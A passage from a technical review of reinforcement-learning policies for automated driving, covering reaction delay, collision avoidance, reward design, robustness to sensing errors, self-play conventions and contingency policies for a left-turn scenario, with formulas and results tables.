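Speed does not appear in this formula, so moving two metres sideways with 7 m/s² of lateral grip takes 0.76 seconds at any speed. Braking must start 0.60 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle at 30 km/h, and 0.99 seconds before at 50 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car can therefore still steer clear after it is too late to brake. For this reason, Castania (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Controls for Vehicle Emergency Maneuvering*, trained one RL policy to steer round a pedestrian and another to brake. The formula is optimistic because it ignores the time the steering takes to build up and assumes that the space beside the obstacle is empty.

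An unavoidable collision state is a state from which every manoeuvre the vehicle can make ends in a collision. Suppose the latency has already passed and a pedestrian stands 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road. The car needs 13.8 metres to stop. If parked cars and oncoming traffic block both sides, a collision is already certain, and under full braking it happens about 1.3 seconds later. If there are two free metres on one side, the car can still steer past the pedestrian.

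Reachability analysis checks for such states systematically. It starts from the car's present state, works out every state the car could reach in the next time step with any permitted steering and braking, and deletes those that overlap an obstacle. It then repeats the process from the states that remain:

$$R_{k+1}=\{f(s,u): s\in R_k,\ u\in U\}\setminus O_{k+1}$$

Here $f$ is the model of the car's motion, $U$ is the set of permitted actions and $O_{k+1}$ is the set of states in collision at step $k+1$. If the set $R$ becomes empty, the present state is an unavoidable collision state. Computing exact sets takes a lot of computation, so programs approximate them. If an overestimate of where the car can go becomes empty, the car can't avoid a collision. Proving that it can avoid one requires an underestimate.

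The answer depends on $O$ and $U$. If $O$ contains everywhere a pedestrian might run, an empty set means that no manoeuvre is guaranteed to avoid a collision, but the pedestrian may still stop in time. If $U$ contains only the policy's own actions, the policy cannot avoid some collisions that the car physically could. For example, the Tartu policies can brake at no more than 4 m/s², so they need 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, ignoring latency, while the simulated tyres would allow a stop in about 14.

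Extra time helps only if the planner uses it. *OnCue* (2026) tests this by keeping each scene the same and changing only how long a previously hidden road user is visible before its path crosses the car's. For one planner, PDM-Closed, collisions fell sharply as this time increased from one second to three. Because a car may avoid a collision without reacting, simply by passing before the other road user arrives, *OnCue* also records whether the planner braked.

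### What delay does to a learned policy

Delay does more harm than lengthening the stopping distance. Weng and Yun delayed the commands of a camera-based driving network in the CARLA simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the network completed at least 92% of its runs. At 200 ms it completed at most 8% and collided in at least 83%, although a car at 50 km/h travels less than three metres in that time. Each setting had only 12 runs, and for delays of 100 ms or more the researchers also lengthened the interval between decisions, so the results don't separate the two effects. Wang and colleagues found a more gradual decline on 220 CARLA routes. The driving score fell from 80 to 76 with a 100 ms delay, to 50 with 500 ms and to 11 with one second.

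Delay can cause this much damage because a policy trained without it learns which action suits the present state. On the road, the policy receives an old state and applies the action to a newer one. A car that has drifted left steers right, but the next few observations still show it on the left, so the policy steers right again and the car overshoots. RL researchers often leave delay out of training. In *Anti-Jerk On-Ramp Merging Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, McPhee and Azad, 2019), for instance, the simulated car carries out each acceleration command instantly.

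The usual remedy is to give the policy its own recent actions. If observations arrive $\Delta$ steps late, the policy receives the augmented state

$$x_t=(s_{t-\Delta},\,a_{t-\Delta},\ldots,a_{t-1}).$$

The policy can use the old state and the actions taken since to work out roughly where its own car is now. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) explains that adding these actions to the input turns the delayed problem back into an ordinary MDP with the same optimum, so standard algorithms apply. However, the input is larger, and *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) notes that learning becomes less efficient as the history grows. With 91 possible actions and a delay of three steps, each observed state can come with about 750,000 different action histories. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for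 Environments with Random Delays* (2025) describes another approach, which is to learn a belief about the current state given $x_t$. Delays that vary from step to step are harder to handle, and *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) lists a separate family of methods for them.

None of these methods can show the policy a sudden change that happened during the delay. The action history records what the car did in that time, but if a child ran out, the child is in neither the old state nor the action history. The optimum that augmentation preserves is therefore only the best performance possible with the delay. *How to Brake?* (2025) trained emergency-braking policies with two RL algorithms for cars that exchange warnings by radio. Both algorithms did better with short radio delays than with long ones. With long delays, they reached nearly the same return because little braking time remained.

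### Smoothness and decision rate

Developers also deliberately slow reactions to make the ride more comfortable. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a lurch. Lin and colleagues trained merging policies with different penalties for jerk and tested each in about 19,000 merges. A small penalty reduced average jerk by 73%, still with no collisions. Larger penalties led to collisions because they made sudden braking count for more relative to a crash. In one example, the car slowed too little and ran into the vehicle ahead. The reward subtracted 1 point for a collision. For going from no braking to full braking in one step, it subtracted 0.225 points at the largest penalty and 0.011 at the small one. The exact penalty at which collisions begin is uncertain because the training algorithm can settle on a different policy each time it runs.

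Hard limits on acceleration and jerk prevent abrupt actions altogether. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with PPO and tested them on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. Without limits, 0.48% of the simulated vehicles collided, compared with 1.65% under limits set at the extremes of human driving and 2.27% under limits suited to ordinary passengers. Much of the first increase may not be a loss of safety, because the unlimited policy could switch from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second, which a real car can't do. The second increase is a real loss of safety in exchange for comfort, since both sets of limits are within a car's abilities. A system can give up speed instead. When *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving* (2021) tightened the jerk limit on emergency manoeuvres, its rule-based policy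 drove more slowly.

The decision rate also limits the time available for a correction. A policy that decides once every $T$ seconds responds to an event at a random time $T/2$ seconds late on average, and $T$ seconds late at worst. Merola, Falchi and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Damage Minimization in Critical Events for Self-driving Vehicles*, chose ten decisions a second for their emergency policy as a compromise between responsiveness and computing load. A low rate makes training easier, because each action has a larger effect and fewer decisions could have caused a given outcome. *DriveMLP* (2026) therefore trains at one decision per second and drives at ten. During training, such a policy may have to wait up to a second before it can respond to a cut-in, so it doesn't practise the faster corrections it can make when driving. *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards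 Tactical Driving Decision Making* (2018) acknowledges that its own method of skipping decisions can also delay or prevent a reaction to a critical event.

The measured effect of making fewer decisions per second varies with the task. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), reducing the rate from 31 to 8 decisions a second made most of the tested controllers noticeably worse, although one kept most of its performance. In *TARC* (2025), a model car learned to drift into a parking space at 4 to 10 decisions a second with no loss of reward. No pedestrian steps in front of the car in that task, so it can keep the same action for a quarter of a second without missing anything.

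## Why learned policies can react badly

A learned policy may respond badly to a sudden change even when there is no delay and it perceives the road correctly. Training reinforces the actions that earned the most reward in the situations and traffic it included. A sudden change can put the car in a situation that training hardly covered, or one where a risky action earned more reward than a safer one.

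### Too little practice with danger

The critic, whose estimates PPO uses to judge each action, learns only from states the simulated car has been in. Suppose that a certain kind of cut-in ends in a collision 1% of the time, and that a batch of training data contains 100 of them. The batch has a 37% chance of containing no collisions, in which case the critic can't learn from it that the cut-in is worse than ordinary driving. If two of the 100 end in collisions, the cut-in looks twice as dangerous as it is. Thousands of examples would reduce both errors, but a simulator of ordinary traffic produces them slowly.

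In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) gave this rarity as a reason standard RL has trouble with risky tasks. Dangerous moments also become rarer as the policy learns to avoid them. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy in Gigaflow, orderly driving between intersections came to dominate the data. The critic already predicted the outcome of such driving well, so the policy learned almost nothing from most samples. The researchers discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those whose outcome differed most from the critic's estimate. This makes better use of the dangerous moments in the data, but it can't add any that the simulator never produced.

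Training over a long enough distance can give a policy practice with rare events. An event that happens once in 10,000 km occurs 300 times in 3 million km and 160,000 times in Gigaflow's 1.6 billion km. In one Gigaflow test, an accident blocked all lanes but one, and cars in the farthest lane merged reliably only after about 90 million km of training. By the end of training, the critic also gave low values to positions where a collision was imminent, so enough practice can correct its estimates.

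Sisask and colleagues trained their policies on much less simulated driving. Their network without memory had 57 years of it, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. They inspected 56 of their policies' failures in Waymax, a simulator built on scenes that Waymo cars recorded. In 14% of these failures, a vehicle ahead or to the side braked and the policy hit it, which is a failure to make a corrective reaction. Lack of practice is a likely cause, but this isn't proven, because their networks are also about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on a different map.

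### An average can accept a disaster

A policy with perfect value estimates may still take risks that a person would refuse, because it maximises an average. Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022), in *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, trained a policy to turn left across cars approaching at 20 m/s. The reward subtracted 5 points for a collision and 0.1 points for every other time step, to encourage the car to finish quickly. Suppose that waiting one more step lowers the probability of a collision by $\Delta p$. Leaving out discounting, waiting pays only if

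$$5\,\Delta p>0.1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \Delta p>0.02.$$

If waiting one step would cut the crash risk by 1.5 percentage points, the best policy under this reward still drives on, which causes one extra crash in every 67 such turns. More training would not help, because the policy already maximizes the reward.

If a collision also ends the episode, the threshold is higher, because a car that crashes avoids the penalties for the remaining steps. With 20 steps to go, it loses a net 3 points by crashing, so waiting raises the expected reward only if it cuts the risk of a crash by more than 3.3 percentage points. With 50 steps to go, the car loses no more points by crashing than by finishing the turn. The Tartu reward avoids this problem by giving points for waypoints, so a car that crashes loses the points it could still have earned.

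A larger penalty could make the policy act on small risks, but the critic would have difficulty estimating its effect. For a one-in-a-million reduction in risk to justify one step of delay, the penalty would have to be 100,000 points. A risk of that size then lowers the average return by 0.1 points, while the return varies between runs with a standard deviation of 100. The critic would need about a million runs from the same state to reduce the sampling error to 0.1 points. Ma and colleagues make the related point that the expected reward can stay high despite a large penalty for failure, because averaging hides the penalty.

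In training, Sisask and colleagues gave each simulated vehicle its own random collision penalty between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, one of the vehicles had a penalty below 0.1, although only about a fifth of random pairs include such a vehicle. The other vehicle's penalty made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver can't always avoid a careless one. Raising the penalty for hitting the edge of the road above 0.25 had no further effect. A designer can thus remove gross carelessness by raising a penalty, but further increases may achieve little.

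### A policy without memory

A policy that receives only current positions and speeds cannot distinguish a car that is speeding up from one that is slowing down. For example, an oncoming car might slow to 6 m/s, apparently to yield, then speed up again and reach 8 m/s when it is 25 metres away. Another car, slowing down from 10 m/s, might pass the same point at the same speed. The policy gets the same input in both cases. If nine out of ten cars with that position and speed yielded during training, the policy has to treat both cars as 90% likely to yield, and it may turn in front of the one that is speeding up. Including one earlier speed measurement in the input would be enough to distinguish them.

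A network without memory cannot detect that a belief has reversed, because it has no record of the earlier belief. Recurrent networks, such as the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, carry a summary of the past from one step to the next.

There is little experimental evidence for this mechanism. Of the two Tartu networks, the one with an LSTM collided in 4.32% of Waymax scenarios and the one without memory in 2.20%. The networks have different architectures and received different amounts of training, so this result does not show that memory is harmful. Gigaflow's policy also has no memory, yet it changed lanes to avoid a car that cut in and went round one that stopped unexpectedly. In those tests, however, the danger was visible in the current positions and speeds.

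Memory matters more when the evidence has disappeared. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the current observation may not show them, and a policy without memory drives past the van as if nobody were there, unless the tracker keeps the hidden pedestrian on its list. But memory is not enough by itself. If drivers in the simulator never change their minds after starting to yield, a recurrent network can learn to ignore the first signs that a driver has decided not to yield after all.

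### Small changes in the observation

The policy that Lecerf and colleagues trained picks whichever of six accelerations, between −4 and 2 m/s², has the highest estimated value. If the estimates are −2.00 for hard braking and −1.99 for speeding up, an error of a few centimetres in another car's position could reverse their order. A single reversal does little harm if the estimates are right. But if the order keeps changing, the car may alternate between braking and accelerating and end up in the middle of the junction, which is worse than sticking with either action. A small error can also produce an input for which the network's estimates are badly wrong.

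The state-adversarial Markov decision process describes this problem formally. It adds an adversary $\nu$ to the ordinary MDP. When the true state is $s$, the adversary shows the policy a false state $\nu(s)$ from a permitted set $B(s)$, for instance all states in which every position is within 20 cm of the truth. The policy acts on the false state, but the car moves, and earns its reward, according to the true one:

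$$a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\nu(s_t)),\qquad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The policy's robust value is its expected return against the worst permitted adversary:

$$V^{\pi}_{\text{rob}}(s)=\min_{\nu}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t+1}\,\middle|\,s_0=s\right].$$

The adversary represents the worst possible error and need not be an attacker. If the policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary MDP with the reward reversed, so a tester can use RL to search for it. A general result also limits the damage:

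$$V^{\pi}(s)-V^{\pi}_{\text{rob}}(s)\ \le\ C\,\max_{s'}\max_{\hat s\in B(s')}D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s'),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of actions. Permitted errors that barely change the action probabilities cannot do much harm, so developers can train for robustness by penalising changes in a policy's actions under small disturbances. The constant $C$ depends on the discount factor $\gamma$ and the size of the rewards. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, as is usual in driving, $C$ is so large that the bound is more useful as a guide to training than as a guarantee.

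This kind of robustness can conflict with reacting to sudden changes. A pedestrian 20 cm outside the lane and one 20 cm inside it are only 40 cm apart. If $B(s)$ allows errors of 40 cm, the penalty pushes the policy to treat the two alike, either by braking for people standing safely at the kerb or by failing to brake for someone who has stepped out. The permitted errors should therefore match the sensors' real errors, because a larger set makes the policy steadier but its reactions slower or weaker.

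Sometimes a policy does badly because its action stays the same. Lecerf and colleagues enlarged the collision zone around the first oncoming car by 50% after training, to represent less certain sensing. Their best policy, which sped up and passed in front of that car, lost much of its return, while a slower policy that passed between the oncoming cars was unaffected. Training had rewarded speed but not spare distance, so the faster policy left very little distance to spare.

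Random variation during training can reduce this fragility. Sisask and colleagues varied how strongly each car responded to steering and acceleration commands by up to 10%, without giving the policy that information. Before they added this variation, their policies steered too much or too little in the CARLA simulator and made no meaningful progress. Gigaflow's training includes noise in the car's own state and motion, and its policy coped with wrong traffic-light states and late-appearing obstacles in recorded scenes. But random errors are milder than the worst case. Ma and colleagues trained against an adversary, which disturbed the car's commands rather than its observations. When the adversary simply opposed the driving policy, it nearly always used the largest disturbance allowed, and the policy became too cautious or learned to handle only that disturbance.

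### Unfamiliar drivers, including polite ones

In chess, a strategy that is optimal against a perfect opponent does at least as well against a weaker one. Driving has no such guarantee, because drivers have to coordinate. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that many different conventions can let everyone drive safely, and that self-play may settle on one that people do not use.

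The Tartu policies did this. In 63 test scenes, two cars would have collided if neither had changed speed, and a yield line required the car on the side road to give way. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way instead. Hiding the yield lines from the policy changed the outcome in only one scene. Two copies of the policy can avoid collisions this way, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

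In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained a policy by self-play and tested it with different kinds of traffic in the same 1,000 highly interactive scenes. Some of the other cars ran networks with aggressive, normal or cautious reward settings. Others followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that keeps a car in its lane at a suitable gap, or a network that imitates people. In the last test, the other cars replayed recorded human trajectories. For comparison, the table includes the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, which generates 15 candidate trajectories and follows the one that scores best.

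| Other traffic | Self-play policy: at-fault collisions | Self-play policy: reached goal | Rule-based planner: at-fault collisions | Rule-based planner: reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the self-play policy | 0.5% | 96.9% | 0.9% | 30.6% |
| Aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% | 0.6% | 35.2% |
| Normal | 3.4% | 88.8% | 0.7% | 30.4% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% | 1.0% | 17.2% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% | 1.7% | 24.8% |
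| Imitation network | 4.6% | 81.5% | 1.0% | 31.3% |
| Replayed humans | 21.2% | 63.7% | 3.1% | 21.2% |

The difference between 0.5% and 0.9% is only four collisions and may be chance, but the rise to 5.9% among cautious drivers is too large for that. A likely explanation is that cautious drivers hesitate where copies of the policy would have moved on, so they are still in a space that the policy learned to treat as clear. In Zoox's Las Vegas crash, too, the other driver had stopped to let the robotaxi pass. The figure for replayed humans probably overstates the danger among real people, who would brake or swerve, but it does show how much the policy depends on others to get out of its way.

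Over 100 billion steps of the same kind of training, the policy's collision rate among IDM cars showed no steady improvement and stayed about ten times its rate among copies of itself. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened the gap between the two rates. The policy has memory, in the form of an LSTM, but this did not solve the problem.

The rule-based planner had fewer collisions in nearly every kind of traffic, partly because it often got stuck. Distelzweig and colleagues also built a hybrid that uses the planner until all its candidates fail. It then simulates the RL policy's eight most probable actions for one second each and picks the best. Among cautious drivers, the hybrid collided in 1.7% of scenes and reached its goal in 67%. When the researchers put their own cautious network in control among IDM cars, it collided slightly more often than the normal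 one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic.

### Policy failures compared with perception failures

All these weaknesses can cause a crash even when the perception software works correctly. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) uses a probabilistic model to compare such policy failures with failures of perception. The model treats a drive as random movement among eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection, whether it is travelling faster than 15 m/s, and whether it needs to brake. The rates of movement between states come from recorded human driving.

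In this model, a hazard is any need to brake at 2 m/s² or more, and accidents happen only during hazards. Perception may detect a hazard late, with an average delay of 0.8 seconds in fast driving between intersections. The policy, which here includes any safety monitor, may also fail after perception detects a hazard on time.

With a perfect policy and perception that overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours (about a year of non-stop driving) is 0.1%, and the probability of a minor one is 0.12%. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of $10^{-5}$, the probability is 1.2% for a serious accident and just over 2% for a minor one. At a policy failure rate of $10^{-6}$, the probability of any accident is well below 1%. When both parts can fail, the probability of an accident still depends mostly on the policy's failure rate, because a late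 detection and a failed response rarely occur for the same hazard.

Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the policy. They describe the gap between the two sets of results as two orders of magnitude, but their figures differ by a factor of 12 to 17. They also acknowledge that the inputs are different kinds of quantity. The perception figure is a probability per hazard and the policy figure is a rate over time, so the two parts do not start out equally reliable.

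The comparison depends even more on what the model assumes about late detection. In the recorded data, the need to brake arises about 170 times an hour during fast driving between intersections. At that rate, a year of driving would include about a million hazards, of which perception would overlook roughly a thousand. If those thousand misses add up to a 0.2% chance of an accident, almost every late detection must be harmless. That assumption may be reasonable for gentle braking behind another car, but not for a child running into the road. The model therefore supports investing in the policy for routine hazards, but gives little evidence about whether the policy or perception matters more in an emergency.

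### What scale and human data can repair

The strongest evidence against these worries comes from Gigaflow, which trained a policy only by self-play and then tested it in simulators not used in training. In nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded drives, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios. By the team's own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting, and two followed red-light violations by other drivers. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team judged five avoidable and the policy's fault, or about one in 8,800 scenarios.

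The other vehicles in both benchmarks follow versions of IDM, the kind of traffic that Distelzweig and colleagues' policy struggled with. Gigaflow's simulated drivers have randomly varied rewards, so the policy meets cautious, reckless and even wrong-way drivers during training. Distelzweig and colleagues accept that this variety is highly effective, but note that training took ten days and that choosing the right mixture takes effort. Variety alone was not enough for Sisask and colleagues in Tartu, who also randomised the rewards but still had at least five times Gigaflow's collision rate in Waymax.

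Gigaflow's best-known figure is an average of more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for US drivers, and one per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. But every simulated vehicle was a copy of the policy with its rewards set for safety, and the team had reduced the noise and raised the decision rate. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, a self-play policy did best among copies of itself. According to *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), which appeared in the same month as the Gigaflow paper, the best RL driving agents still crashed far more often than human drivers.

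In CARLA, 20% of the Gigaflow policy's infractions came from pedestrians or cyclists who darted off the pavement and did not react to the car's evasive manoeuvre. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues consider these a limitation of the benchmark, because a policy could avoid them only by adapting to that particular script. The script is unrealistic because people usually try to save themselves. Still, a person running out from the pavement is a standard emergency, and a driver who expects one can slow down beforehand.

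It is unclear how much of Gigaflow's success comes from self-play itself. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy that controlled one car among mixed traffic with a self-play version that also controlled up to ten of its neighbours. The average scores were similar, although the self-play versions had twice as many training updates. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends large-scale self-play to camera images, which Gigaflow does not use. However, it trains with DAgger, a form of imitation learning, because RL would need too much simulated experience for a network of that size.

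Human data can help where self-play produces the wrong conventions. Cornelisse and colleagues first fitted a small network $\tau$ to recorded human driving, then trained a new policy by self-play with an extra penalty for departing from it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\Big].$$

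The penalty applies to the observations $o$ that the policy meets in its own driving, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The rest of the reward was 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. In 10,000 new scenes with replayed human traffic, plain self-play caused at-fault collisions in 2.1% of cases. Adding 30 minutes of human data reduced the rate to 0.7%, and three hours reduced it to 0.6%. The best pure imitation model, trained on 52 days of data, had a rate of 1.6%. However, the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data left the road in 1.4% of scenes, compared with 0.6% for plain self-play. The 2.1% collision rate for plain self-play is not comparable with the 21.2% in the table, because Distelzweig and colleagues chose unusually interactive scenes and trained their policy differently.

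RL fine-tuning, as in *CLEAR* and *MindDrive*, starts with a policy learned from human driving and then trains it further with RL. Starting from human behaviour should help the policy handle unfamiliar drivers, and the RL stage should help it handle errors that build up during a drive. The policy still needs practice with dangerous situations, because the human data offer little guidance in a sudden conflict. Its reaction then depends on what it learned from the reward and the simulator.

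## Training a policy to recover

In robotics, contingency planning means preparing a second plan before knowing whether it will be needed. A driver does this by holding a foot over the brake when approaching a crossing beside a parked van, in case somebody steps out. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a contingency as a "known unknown". Designers know what form the event could take, such as a cut-in or a failed sensor, but not when or whether it will happen.

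A reactive planner follows its normal plan until it detects an event, then switches to a prepared response. A proactive planner chooses its current action so that it can still respond to every event it anticipates. In older systems, the prepared response is often a fixed sequence of commands that does not adjust to how other drivers react. With RL, the response can instead come from a second learned policy. Lecerf and colleagues trained such a policy for a left turn in which the car's belief about an oncoming driver may change at the last second.

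### A second policy for the left turn

The simulated car follows a fixed path across the junction and controls only its acceleration. It cannot observe which oncoming drivers are aggressive and which are cooperative, and even the cooperative ones don't stop completely for it. The ordinary policy was trained only among aggressive drivers, with a penalty of 5 points for a collision and 0.1 for each time step without one. It learned to cross as fast as it could without hitting anyone.

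The contingency policy learns the same task among the same aggressive drivers, with an added penalty for driving like the ordinary policy. The penalty depends on how much of a run each policy spends at each speed $v$:

$$\mathcal{M}=\int\big|p_1(v)-p_*(v)\big|\,dv,\qquad R^{\text{pen}}=-\frac{\alpha}{\mathcal{M}+\delta}.$$

Here $p_1$ is the distribution of speeds in the contingency policy's run, and $p_*$ is the average distribution in the ordinary policy's recent driving. If each distribution adds up to 1, $\mathcal{M}$ ranges from 0, when the two are identical, to 2, when they have no speed in common. Lecerf and colleagues set $\alpha=3$ and $\delta=0.1$, so the penalty falls from 30 points to 1.4 as $\mathcal{M}$ rises from 0 to 2. Whenever $\mathcal{M}$ is below 0.5, the penalty for resembling the ordinary policy is larger than the penalty for a collision. The ordinary policy was fast,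 and after about 150,000 training steps the contingency policy began to settle on a slower crossing.

The penalty does not account for safety, as Lecerf admits in the thesis with an analogy. Someone who wears a shirt on sunny days could prepare for a change in the weather by taking an umbrella or by leaving the shirt at home. Both plans differ from the usual one, but only the umbrella helps if it rains. Lecerf proposes a better method for future work, which is to look for a likely change to the environment that would alter the best policy, then train a policy for the changed environment.

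### Practising the hand-off

The contingency policy has to take over in the middle of a manoeuvre it did not begin. Ordinary training hardly covers these hand-off states, the states in which control passes to the contingency policy. A policy that always approaches the junction slowly never has to brake hard from high speed a few metres before it, so its value estimates for that situation are poor. Random exploration rarely reaches such states either, because getting to one can take several random actions in a row. If one action in 100 is random, a run of five random actions starts at only one step in ten billion.

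Lecerf and colleagues therefore started half of the contingency policy's training episodes in states stored from the ordinary policy's driving, using only those in which the car had not yet crossed. This has the same effect as letting the ordinary policy drive for a random number of steps before the contingency policy takes over. The contingency policy handled hand-offs less well when fewer episodes started this way, and its training became less stable when more did. In some of the stored states, a collision may already be unavoidable, and no amount of training can teach the policy to recover from those.

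### Choosing which policy drives

At every time step a planner decides which of the two policies controls the car. For each oncoming driver it begins with both types equally likely. It compares the driver's observed speed with the speeds that its simulator predicts for a cooperative and an aggressive driver, and it drops a type if the difference exceeds a threshold. It then draws $M$ combinations of driver types, $\mu_1,\ldots,\mu_M$, from those still possible and simulates each policy against each combination:

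$$\hat P_{\text{crash}}(\pi)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}C(\pi,\mu_i),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the simulated run ends in a collision and 0 if it does not. The policy with the lower estimate chooses one action, and the planner starts again with the next observation. The belief about a driver can thus move from 50% to certainty in one step, and control can change hands in the same step.

For example, two oncoming drivers of unknown type give four combinations of types. If the ordinary policy crashes in one of the four and the contingency policy in none, the contingency policy drives. Once a driver's speed rules out the dangerous combination, both crash estimates are zero and the ordinary policy can drive again. The rule does not favor faster crossings, so the controller's fast crossings suggest that the ordinary policy usually took over when the estimates were tied.

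Lecerf and colleagues tested five controllers on 200 sampled configurations of driver types. The average scores they report exclude runs that ended in a crash. The last column below includes those runs at −5 points each, which is generous because it does not count the time before the crash.

| Controller | Success rate | Average score without crashes | Average score with crashes, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
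| Ordinary policy | 0.496 | −1.200 | −3.12 |
| Contingency policy, no hand-off practice | 0.885 | −1.500 | −1.90 |
| Contingency policy, with hand-off practice | 0.954 | −1.466 | −1.63 |
| Planner and both policies, no hand-off practice | 0.890 | −1.380 | −1.78 |
| Planner and both policies, with hand-off practice | 1.000 | −1.238 | −1.24 |

The ordinary policy failed about half the time because cooperative drivers, which it had never encountered, slowed down into its path. The full combination had no crashes and, at 0.1 points per step, took about 12.4 steps to cross, compared with 12.0 in the ordinary policy's successful runs and 14.7 for the contingency policy alone.

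Most of the gain over the ordinary policy came from the contingency policy itself, which reached a success rate of 0.885 even without hand-off practice. Adding a planner that correctly detects danger and switches to the contingency policy helped little unless that policy had practised taking over. The planner raised the success rate from 0.885 to 0.890, or one configuration in 200, without that practice, and from 0.954 to 1.000 with it.

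The perfect score, no crashes in 200 configurations, is compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 1.5%. The results average four runs over a single random seed, so they don't show whether retraining would produce equally good policies. The tests also took place in a simulator where the sensors detect every car and the self-driving car carries out every command exactly.

The planner's simulator also contained both driver types. Neither policy had encountered a cooperative driver in training, but the planner could already simulate one and only had to identify which type was approaching. The experiment therefore shows recovery from a mistaken belief about the driver when the correct type is already in the simulator. A driver who starts to yield and then speeds up might match neither type, and the rule as written would then leave the planner with nothing to simulate. None of the five controllers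 was a single policy trained among both types, which would have been a useful comparison.

An earlier paper by Lecerf and colleagues extends the penalty to any number of contingency policies, each of which must differ from all those before it. More policies cover more situations, but the number of penalty terms grows with the square of the number of policies. With a planner, each extra policy also needs its own set of simulations at every step, which adds latency.

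### Informing the policy about gaps in perception

A policy may be able to adjust without a second policy if it receives a signal when its perception is unreliable. In *Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated car that had to drive 150 metres along a straight road behind two vehicles that kept braking. The car could accelerate and brake but not steer. Its policy received a 100-pixel overhead image from which the researchers had erased vehicles. It also received a four-digit code identifying exactly which vehicles were missing: the nearest one ahead, all those ahead, the one behind, or all of them.

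The researchers trained three versions with PPO. The first trained only on correct images and always collided when the nearest vehicle ahead was missing from the image. The second trained on images with gaps but without the code. It drove slowly, kept its distance and braked often, even when the image was complete. With complete images, it finished the route in about 70% of tests. The third trained on images with gaps and also received the code. It braked less than the second and followed more closely when the code indicated that it could see the vehicles ahead.

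However, the informed policy finished only 20 of 60 tests in which the gaps changed during the drive, the same conditions it had trained in, and on average it covered slightly less distance than the uninformed policy. It also increased its following distance only slowly after the code indicated that the vehicles ahead were missing. Some of that lag is physical, since the distance can grow only as fast as the difference between the two vehicles' speeds. The information changed how the policy drove, but there is little evidence that it made the driving safer.

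The code indicated that a vehicle was missing but not where it was. The policy had no memory, so it could not combine this warning with the vehicle's last visible position. The code was also always correct, whereas perception software in a real car would have to estimate its own gaps, and the gaps it fails to detect are the most dangerous.

### Policies with memory

A recurrent policy chooses its action from a running summary of the past, $h_t=g(h_{t-1},o_t)$, instead of from the latest observation $o_t$ alone. The network learns $g$ along with the rest of the policy, so the summary comes to hold whatever raised the return in training. In the left turn, the summary might record that an oncoming driver slowed down and then stopped slowing. Engineers don't have to list driver types or write a rule for updating the belief.

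The policy must then learn from the training traffic what the engineer left out. It would need practice among both of Lecerf's driver types and, for a true reversal, among drivers who change their minds halfway. In their earlier paper, Lecerf and colleagues prefer several specialised policies because training a single policy to adapt to every variant of the environment takes many more samples.

Feeding the policy its last few observations together is simpler, but they cover only a short time. At ten observations per second, the last five span about half a second, so they no longer include a pedestrian who has been hidden behind a van for two seconds.

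A planner with an explicit belief is easier to extend than a recurrent policy, which has to be retrained for each new driver type. An engineer can add a third driver type to the simulator in Lecerf's planner without retraining the two existing policies, though they may perform poorly against the new type.

### Learning the range of outcomes

Distributional RL estimates how the return of each action is distributed and not just its average, so that in principle a small chance of disaster remains visible. Risk-sensitive RL uses that information to choose actions. A common measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes:

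$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha}F_Z^{-1}(u)\,du,$$

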